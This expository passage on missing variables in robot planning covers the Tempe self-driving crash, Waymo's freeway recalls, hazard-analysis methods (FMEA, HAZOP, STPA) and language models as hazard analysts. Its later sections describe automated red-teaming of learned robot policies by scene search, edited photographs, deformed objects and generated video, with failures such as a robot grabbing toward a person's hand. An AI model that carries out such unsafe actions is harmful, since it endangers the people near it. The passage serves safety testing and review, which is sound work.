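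The software then held off braking for one second. The company had designed this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the employee had a chance to take over, but it gave her no alert. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so within its limits would prevent the crash altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow the car gradually. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

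### The model, the operator and the company

Several software faults contributed to the crash, and only some were missing variables. The clearest omission was that the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept labeling the person a pedestrian for long enough.

Each time the label changed, the car also discarded the positions it had recorded moments before, which was probably the more important omission in this case. A single position doesn't show which way someone is walking, so in the terms of a Markov decision process, the state after each change lacked information relevant to what would happen next.

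The wrong labels were perception errors, and the braking delay was a rule that worked as designed. These faults interacted with the omissions. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted her path even with the wrong label. A crossing goal for pedestrians would have applied to her only if the software had labeled her a pedestrian, which it never did. The NTSB partly attributes the wrong label to the lack of any allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks, so fixing that omission might have improved both the label and the path prediction.

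After the crash, the company changed its software so that it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and no longer delayed braking. It then simulated the crash with a newer version. The simulated car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, but the company tested the new version as a whole, so the result doesn't show which change was essential.

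The people involved already knew about the missing factor. The company's training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they had encountered such pedestrians while testing. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Interviewing a few operators might have been enough to get the missing goal added.

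The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and didn't look up again until about 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and prevent the crash.

Her behavior was also a predictable result of the job. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. She had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. The company had evidence of the problem because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year. Yet supervisors rarely watched video from the operator-facing cameras, and about five months before the crash the company had cut each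 car's crew from two people to one.

The company had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. The Volvo's radar and the company's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system didn't rely on the company's software for predictions, so it could have compensated for what those predictions left out.

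The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash. It lists the company's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The operator's inattention does not rule out flaws in the planning model, so a reviewer still needs to know what the model lacked, regardless of who was responsible for watching the road.

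### Waymo's freeway closures

Reviewers usually have much less detail than the Tempe record provides. In June 2026, for example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The main public source on the recall is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

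The form lists 13 entries and mentions "other events" without describing them. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began resuming freeway service on June 25.

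Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, a software update on November 6, and three more entries a few days later. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5. If both accounts describe the same three cars and the November 5 date is correct, the cars entered before the update, so their entries are not evidence of whether it worked.

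Starting November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. Waymo responded that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets. On November 19, it filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they involved 4,488 vehicles and that the problems were entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

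It is hard to tell whether any of this involved a missing variable. The June form attributes the entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both, but Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. Wrong priorities are a rule error, because software can't rank a construction zone below another hazard unless it already represents construction zones. Failure to recognize a zone could be a perception error, if the software had the right category but missed the cones, or a missing variable, if the software had no way to represent some type of closure.

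The Phoenix entries are the best evidence of an omission. Those closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars set out. The remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones, which suggests that Waymo's route planning had lacked some of this information or used it poorly. On the whole, though, the form fits a rule or perception error better than a missing variable.

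Two of Waymo's other recalls have clearer explanations:

| Recall | What the cars did | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for school buses, then drove on too early | Wrong priority between two rules |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flooded lanes but might not stop | Wrong response to a detected hazard |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | Wrong priority, failure to recognize the zone, or both |

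NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the school bus failure developed. Waymo's software had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The rule caused no trouble until August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as an obstruction and make the car drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Every relevant fact was in the model, so adding variables would not have helped. The fault appeared only after another part of the software changed, which is a good reason to repeat a review after each major update.

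The flooding case also involved a hazard that the software could represent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable, and slow down without stopping. An older recall, mentioned in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026), may be closer to a missing variable. It concerned inaccurate predictions of how a towed vehicle would move. A towed vehicle follows the truck, whichever way its own wheels point, so a model that treats it as an ordinary car may predict the wrong path. However, the article doesn't say what caused the inaccurate predictions.

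Waymo maintains that its cars make roads safer overall. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, the company said its data confirm that the cars reduce the kinds of crashes people cause when impaired, distracted or mistaken. Even if that is right, an overall crash rate is weak evidence about construction zones, because it doesn't count entries that end without a crash. A reviewer would need to count all entries and compare them with the number of closures the cars encountered.

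### The upstream decision point

Few good options remained by the time the Tempe software detected an emergency. Kuipers argues that designers should pay more attention to the decisions made before an emergency. His example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about a self-driving car speeding toward pedestrians on a narrow street. Participants choose whether the car should kill the pedestrians or crash into a barrier and kill its passengers.

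Kuipers objects that the model behind this question starts too late. It leaves out what he calls the upstream decision point, the moment when the street narrowed and the car's speed became too high for the conditions. A wider model would include that point, and the best action there would be to slow down enough to stop safely if someone appeared. Human drivers learn to do this. Driving tests commonly include a question about what to do when a ball bounces into the road, and the right answer is to slow down or stop because a child may be running after it.

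Slowing down early helps a lot because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 49 meters to stop from 45 mph and about 20 meters from 25 mph. If a pedestrian steps out 30 meters ahead, only the slower car can stop in time.

Kuipers accepts that a car could still face such a dilemma however carefully it drives, and some readers might argue that its designers should therefore decide in advance whom to protect. But he points out that every option is terrible by then. Only the wider model includes a good choice, which is to slow down earlier. Because a car that slows for every possible hazard will make slow progress, designers still have to work out which signs of danger justify slowing down.

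In Tempe, the decision that led to the emergency came about five seconds before impact, when the software had detected something in the road but could not classify it consistently. The car kept going at about 44 mph because every path the software predicted for the object stayed clear of the car's. A model that included the possibility of a person crossing there would have given the car a reason to slow down at once. In the company's later simulation, the car braked early enough to avoid the woman, so the emergency in which the old software delayed braking never arose.

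## Using independent reviewers and hazard analysis

A review should collect what people who work with the robot already know. Uber's test operators, for example, knew about pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Showing these people the model and asking whether anything is missing is probably not enough, because experiments suggest that people are bad at spotting what a list leaves out.

### The car that will not start

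Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) describes an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree for a car that fails to start had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, and two groups saw trees with three of the branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

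Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have added their share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, including those from a repeat with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
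| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first student group, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. By the same logic, a short list of hazards may make a robot look safer than a long one would.

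Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students, but by their figures the mechanics did a little better. On the same tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved 16%. The mechanics still left more than half of the missing share out of "other", and their groups had only 13 and 16 people.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which causes belong under "other", and that they trust whoever drew the tree. All three could affect someone reviewing a planning model, especially if a respected colleague built it.

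The experiment is limited as evidence about reviews because the participants were dividing up failures, and nobody told them to search for missing causes. People may do better when finding omissions is the whole task, and better still if they start from a blank page.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down reasons for the failure. In 2007 Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the method, cited in its support an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. His often-repeated summary is that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome.

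In *The premortem*, Collins compares this summary with the 1989 research and finds the summary overstated. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. If a reviewer would normally list ten factors, the result suggests that a premortem might produce thirteen, but it is no evidence that the extra three would be right.

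More candidates still help the team find missing variables, because it can discard poor ones later. But Gandhi (2021) found a drawback to premortems in three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Compared with other exercises, especially imagining a success, the premortem reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame outside causes such as bad luck. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

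The participants were thinking about their own individual performance, so the finding may not apply to engineering teams. If it does, a premortem on a delivery robot could produce mostly explanations like faulty batteries and careless passers-by. A better prompt focuses on the model: "The robot has dropped 40 trays in its first six months in the new building. What is true of this building that our model leaves out?"

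### Assigned and real dissenters

A team that agrees about its model may appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In the experiment, as described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others agreed with her that the amount should be low. In one condition, a third person agreed too. In the others, that person argued for a high amount, either as a true opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments followed the same script each time, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed.

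Varol (2018) reports that, in this line of research, groups with an appointed devil's advocate showed little more original thinking than groups with no dissenter, and that only genuine dissent raised the number and quality of solutions. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a person who truly disagrees stimulates others' thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

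A devil's advocate may still be useful if no real dissenter is available. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. This result is relevant because a model review looks for assumptions. But the study compared two formal methods with each other, so its result doesn't contradict Nemeth's.

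In robotics, real dissenters are often easy to find, such as the engineer who wanted to keep a variable the team dropped or the cleaner who thinks the robot will never handle the back corridor.

### Three structured methods

Even a sincere, independent reviewer can run out of ideas. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, a set of methods for asking the same questions about each part of a system in turn.

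In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component, each way it could fail, and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) classes FMEA as a bottom-up method because it starts with the components. For the tray-carrying robot, an analyst might ask what happens if dirt covers the distance sensor. If a dirty sensor makes a blocked corridor look clear, the planning model may need a variable for whether the sensor is working.

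FMEA is good at finding parts that could break, but weaker at finding accidents in which nothing breaks. A robot can fall on a wet floor even when its motors, wheels and software all work as designed. Going through parts one at a time also makes it easy to miss a single cause that disables several at once. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables controlling them ran close together.

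In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team states the intention of each step, then applies a fixed set of guide words to imagine departures from it. The method comes from the chemical industry, where a team might examine the flow through each pipe. For a robot, the intention might be "carry the tray through the short corridor in one minute".

| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Factor that the model may lack |
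|---|---|---|
| No | The robot can't get through | Whether the fire door is shut |
| More | The robot goes faster than planned | A slope |
| Less | The wheels have less grip | Whether the floor is wet |
| As well as | Something else is in the corridor | A cleaning cart |
| Other than | The tray holds something unexpected | Open cups of soup |
| Late | The tray arrives after the meal | When people eat |

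The guide words make a team consider departures that nobody has seen yet. But "less" helps the team identify the wet floor as a hazard only if someone thinks to apply it to grip, as well as to speed or battery charge. Elhosary and Moselhi (2024) describe conventional HAZOP as slow, expensive and heavily dependent on human judgment.

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, the analyst draws the system as controllers, the processes they control, and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a program or a person, and it acts on its own model of the process. If that model is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command even when it is working correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA is meant for accidents caused by unsafe interactions between parts that all function correctly, which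 older methods were not designed to predict.

STPA therefore fits the problem of missing variables best, since a planning model is a controller's model of the process. FMEA and HAZOP still belong in a review, because a broken sensor is easier to find by listing parts, as FMEA does, and a HAZOP team doesn't have to draw the control structure correctly first.

### STPA on a wet floor

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways a controller's command could be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. The analyst considers all four for every command the controller can give. The table does this for the command that the tray-carrying robot's planner can give to send the robot into the short corridor.

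| Type | Unsafe case | What the planner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The corridor is dry, but the planner sends urgent medicine the long way | How urgent the delivery is |
| Given | The planner sends the robot in while the floor is wet | Whether the floor is wet |
| Wrong time or order | The robot checks the floor, waits for its tray, and enters after a cleaner has mopped | How old the last check is |
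| Wrong duration | The floor turns wet halfway along, and the robot keeps going | Whether the floor ahead is wet, and whether the robot can turn back |

The last two rows show why adding one variable might not be enough. A model with a single entry for wetness, set when the robot departs, would handle the case in the second row but still send the robot onto a freshly mopped floor.

At this stage the analyst assumes the worst case and ignores existing safeguards, so a colleague can't end the discussion by saying "the cleaners always put up a sign". The analyst can leave a cell empty if no unsafe case exists. For example, a table in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) about engineers shutting down an AI model lists shutting it down too early and too late, but has a dash under duration.

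The next step is to ask why the planner would give each unsafe command. In the wet corridor example, the planner's model uses one fall rate for all floors, and its only feedback is an occasional fall. It therefore needs both the missing variable and a sensor to measure it. In STPA terms, the Tempe car's delayed braking was a command given too late.

People also change their behavior in response to safety measures. Slovic and colleagues mention levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise. If a robot can detect wet floors, cleaners may stop putting out warning signs for it, and a sensor fault will then do more damage. The analyst can catch this by including the cleaners in the diagram as controllers with their own picture of the situation.

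### Language models as hazard analysts

All three methods take a lot of time, but language models can fill in the forms in minutes. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early experiment in which a human analyst questioned a model about possible causes of hazards. Diemert and Weber found something useful in 64% of the model's responses. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity system. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate alone but could outperform human experts with careful design.

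Later studies of models working alone found many invalid hazards. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of an industrial plant. The cheapest model produced a full HAZOP worksheet for about one cent. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can look professional and still be mostly wrong. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, a reviewer would keep between 6 and 13 of them.

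*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, doing STPA unaided, failed to use systems thinking or to follow up their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness because each step of STPA builds on the one before. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models completed individual STPA tasks. The study used analyses that engineers had already built, which may explain the better result.

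Models also tend to leave out details of a particular place. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from real car-safety projects. Each case described a driving situation in which the car produces unintended power. The models were good at naming who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for the chain of events leading to the hazard. They often omitted road curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic.

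In one example, the experts described a car accelerating downhill into the vehicle ahead, while the model described a straight road. The printed scenario doesn't mention a hill, so the experts may have had information that the model wasn't given. A reviewer of a robot's plan has the same problem if the site description omits a slope or a wet floor.

The nine models did worse when they had to judge how serious a hazard was. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, gives its lowest rating, QM, to hazards that need no special safety measures. Wu and colleagues found that the models wrongly gave this rating to 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated higher, and to 41.0% when the models had to write out their reasoning first. A model asked which factors are negligible might therefore dismiss many that matter, and give a plausible explanation each time.

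Some of the hazards that models report are trivial. *EMBGuard* (2026), a project on hazard warnings for household robots, includes a picture of an oil lamp with a plastic bag against its base. The model answered, "The shelf is made of wood." It correctly reported liquid on the floor when shown a pool of water by a dishwasher.

A reviewer can also catch every hazard without finding the right variable if it flags almost everything. In *WAtcher* (2026), models judged whether a robot's planned movements were hazardous. In one set of questions, the knife cut stayed the same while a person's hand was either in danger or safely away. Eight models caught every hazard, but seven of them also flagged at least 86% of the safe cases. Those seven were reacting to the knife rather than to the position of the hand, which determined whether the cut was hazardous. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged 14% of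 the safe cases. On another task, hanging a mug on a rack, seven models missed all seven cases in which the mug hit the rack.

None of this shows how many real hazards a model can add to an expert's list. Lee and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compared the models with references written by experts, which works well for finding hazards a model missed but poorly for finding those the experts missed. Until someone directly measures what models add, a team can treat a model as an inexpensive extra reviewer whose suggestions all need checking.

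### When to show people the model's list

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to have a language model write the first hazard list and an engineer check it, as most teams would naturally do. The engineer will spend most of the time verifying what is on the list, think mainly in its categories, and doubt any hazard that isn't on it. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the first draft took only minutes.

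Siddique illustrates the effect with a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and a model finds 65%. If the engineer reads the model's list first, the four effects together cut the chance of finding a hazard that the model missed from 85% to

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 9%

The factors represent narrower thinking, less time for independent search, self-doubt and a shorter schedule. The pair then finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 68% of hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the model to find gaps, Siddique's formula gives about 90%.

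Siddique chose these values for illustration, so the percentages are not predictions. With milder effects, the model's list could help even if the engineer read it first. Experiments provide better evidence for having the engineer read it later. People who saw an incomplete fault tree didn't notice what was missing, and a language model's list is likely to be incomplete too. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

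### Running the review

These results support having every reviewer, human or machine, write a list of factors before seeing anyone else's. The reviewers need to know the robot's task and the site, but they should see the model's existing variables only after finishing their lists. The coordinator then pools the lists, removes duplicates, and lets reviewers argue about what remains. The original lists are worth keeping because the overlap between them can help estimate how many factors everyone missed.

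At least some reviewers should be people who already work where the robot will be used. The mechanics' results in the fault-tree experiment show that experience alone doesn't make people notice gaps, so a cleaner asked to approve a list of variables may not notice what is missing. Asking the cleaner to describe a night shift, including what gets wet, moved or locked, is more likely to reveal a missing variable.

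A language model needs the same site details. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person being served and a statement of the robot's capabilities, and it reports unknowns as well as hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* warns that a single request to list hazards often produces answers with no consistent structure. An answer that goes through the guide words or the four types of unsafe command is easier for a reviewer to check.

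Most proposed factors will not go into the model. For each rejected factor, the team should write down why it seemed negligible and what would change that judgment. "Unlikely" is not a sufficient reason, because a rare accident can still be serious. A record for the tray-carrying robot might look like this:

| Factor | Proposed by | Decision | Reason | Look again if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | Cleaner | Add | When wet, the short corridor takes 17 minutes longer on average than the long one | |
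| Time since mopping | Night porter | Leave out | The robot checks the floor ahead throughout the trip | The robot checks only before it leaves |
| Doormat | Engineer | Leave out | It costs 2 seconds on a route that saves 60 | The delay approaches a minute |
| Wall color | Language model | Leave out | The robot's sensors don't use it | Someone installs a camera for navigation |

A person should make these decisions, given how often the models in Wu and colleagues' tests dismissed serious hazards.

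## Searching automatically for conditions that break a robot's policy

Hazard analysis works best when reviewers can read the robot's planning model, but many newer robots have no such model. They run a trained policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, and the network contains no list of variables to check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that these policies are sensitive to lighting, object position and the wording of instructions, and that designers may be unable to anticipate some of the resulting failures. A reviewer can still change the robot's surroundings and test whether the policy still works, and a program can do much of this automatically.

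### How the search works

Most automated searches follow the same four steps:

1. Choose a set of environmental factors, such as lighting and table height.
2. Search for settings of those factors at which the policy's success rate drops.
3. Confirm the worst settings on a real robot.
4. Retrain the policy with data from those settings, then test it again there and in ordinary conditions.

Real robots are too slow for step 2. Twelve factors that can each be normal or changed give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take 81,920 trials. Researchers therefore search with a simulator, edited photographs or generated video, and use the real robot only for step 3.

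*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes each simulated scene with 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colors of the table background and reflections. The program runs the policy four times in each scene and uses the results to choose new scenes. A search for failures alone might find the same weakness hundreds of times, so the program also favors scenes that produce a new pattern of activity inside the network. Finally, it retrains the policy on the policy's own successful runs in the difficult scenes.

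Because retraining needs successful runs, the program gives a scene a failure score of zero if all four runs fail. A scene in which the policy fails 90% of the time would therefore get a zero about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This scoring rule makes sense for collecting training data, but a reviewer looking for missing variables should keep a separate list of the scenes where all four runs fail.

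A drop in success doesn't show whether a variable is missing. A policy that fails under blue light is reacting to something it should ignore, since the light doesn't change how a robot should grasp a block. If the policy fails when the table is raised, it isn't using information it needs to put the hand in the right place. More training data can correct both faults if the robot's sensors register the difference. If they don't, retraining can only teach the policy what works best on average, as with the full and empty mugs.

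### Predicting failures from edited photographs

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced RoboART, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how a change in the surroundings will affect a policy without first testing the change on a robot. They applied it to two grasping policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations at a table with a pink background. In ordinary conditions, each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials.

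RoboART makes a prediction in three steps:

1. Edit: An image generator changes one factor in photographs from the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person close to the table. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, picks the best or rejects them all. This produces 100 edited images per factor.
2. Score: The policy processes each edited image, and RoboART records the network's internal representation of it, which is a long list of numbers. The score is the average distance between this list and the most similar lists from ordinary training images.
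3. Predict: RoboART sets a threshold that about 35% of ordinary images exceed, to match the policy's 35% failure rate. It then counts how many edited images exceed the same threshold.

The prediction is

predicted success rate = 1 − (edited images above the threshold ÷ all edited images)

For example, if 80 of 100 images of a raised table exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 20%. The method assumes that a policy fails when an image is unfamiliar to it. The threshold makes the number of flagged images match the number of failures in ordinary conditions, but the flagged images may not be the ones where the robot fails.

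Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's predictions with more than 500 hardware trials in twelve changed conditions: three colors of light, three table backgrounds, four distracting objects, a person near the table, and a different table height. Changing the table height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the training data included many object positions. A person standing nearby made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the change in table height would do more harm.

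Across the twelve conditions, the predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. RoboART also ranked the conditions by difficulty fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

### What a gap of 0.19 means for a decision

Some of the gap comes from chance variation in the hardware trials. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials will be off by about 0.09 on average. Majumdar and colleagues describe their errors as roughly within the range of this noise. That description fits the error of 0.10, but it is generous for the error of 0.19, which is about twice the average error expected from chance alone.

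Suppose RoboART predicts a 60% success rate under the lights in a new warehouse. Its average error of 0.19 would put the true rate at 41% or 79%, and some errors will be larger. If the robot handles 200 objects a day, it would fail on 118 of them at the lower rate and 42 at the higher. An operator who needs at least 50% success can't tell from this prediction whether the robot will meet that requirement, and one who needs 99% will get almost no help from the method.

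The predictions are more useful for deciding what to test first. If the predicted success rate is 15% with a raised table and 60% with a person nearby, errors of 19 percentage points in opposite directions would give 34% and 41%, so the table would still be the bigger problem. A team with time for 100 hardware trials could run 20 in each of the four conditions with the lowest predicted success rates. It should spend the other 20 on a condition that RoboART predicts is harmless, because otherwise it would never find out if such a prediction was wrong.

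Majumdar and colleagues also used the predictions to choose new training data. They predicted that one policy would do worst under blue light, with a changed table height and against a blue background, so they collected about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions. Retraining the policy multiplied its success rate in these conditions by 2 to 7. It also multiplied the rate by 2 to 5 under other lights and backgrounds, where they had collected no new data, and improved performance in ordinary conditions.

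Large multiples are easier to reach from a low starting point. A rise from 10% to 70% is sevenfold, whereas a policy that starts at 65% can't double its success rate. The baseline was also the original policy, not one retrained on the same amount of data from other conditions, so the result shows that the extra data helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing it with RoboART.

### Deforming objects until the robot fails

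*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests shape changes in a physics simulator, because an edited photograph can't show whether a slightly thicker handle will slip out of the gripper. A person or a vision-language model chooses points to move on the surface of an object's 3D model, while other points stay fixed. The program creates a batch of deformed objects, runs the policy on each, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, moves some of their points again, and repeats.

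The table shows the drop in success rate as a percentage of its original value. For example, a 76% drop from a success rate of 80% would leave about 19%.

| Task | Language model chose the points | Person chose the points | Small deformations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, using known positions | 67% | 74% | 61% |
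| Inserting a plug, using 3D points from its surface | 78% | 72% | 43% |

In the last column, the model chose the points for grasping and people chose them for the other tasks. Success fell by at least 43% even with small deformations, so the method doesn't depend on extreme shapes.

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed four of the deformed objects and tested them with real robots, running 40 trials for each plug and 20 for each household object.

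| Object | Success with original shape | Success with deformed shape | Deformed shape, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first deformation | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, second deformation | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not tested |

Retraining took place entirely in simulation, with a separate policy for each plug shape. The retrained policies still inserted the original plug 85% and 95% of the time, close to the 90% before retraining.

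These trials are strong evidence that the weaknesses exist outside the simulator. They don't show how often the robot would encounter such shapes, because the program searches for the worst shape it can find. A bottle that the robot drops 70% of the time matters in practice only if the robot is likely to handle similar bottles. Goel and colleagues also say that their method doesn't explain why a shape causes failure, so a person still has to work out what the policy lacks.

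### Testing a policy inside generated video

A video generator trained on robot recordings can predict what the cameras will show after a given movement. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next movement, and the generator then predicts the result of that movement. Repeating this cycle tests the policy without a robot, though the test is only as accurate as the generator's predictions.

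*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy this way and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The policy controlled a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The video tests ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. Like RoboART, the method is better for comparing options than for deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

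Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add a toy, change the background or replace the object the robot had to move. For the best version of the policy, they correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm and an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Watching the videos also helped explain some failures, such as the robot reaching for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

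They used the same method to look for dangerous behavior. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot in the video touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. Both failures happened again when the team recreated the scenes with real props. The videos lasted only eight seconds, people had to score them, and the generator sometimes made new objects appear when the gripper touched something. Such a generator could easily miss a slow leak or a slipping grip.

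An ordinary video test can also miss a rare failure by chance. Many video generators start from random noise, and different noise can lead to different outcomes for the same movement. If a spill appears in 5% of the possible videos, ten random videos will all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, adjust the noise until the video shows a failure that someone has described, such as "the coffee beans spill". Their method tries to increase

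log p(yes) − log p(no) + plausibility

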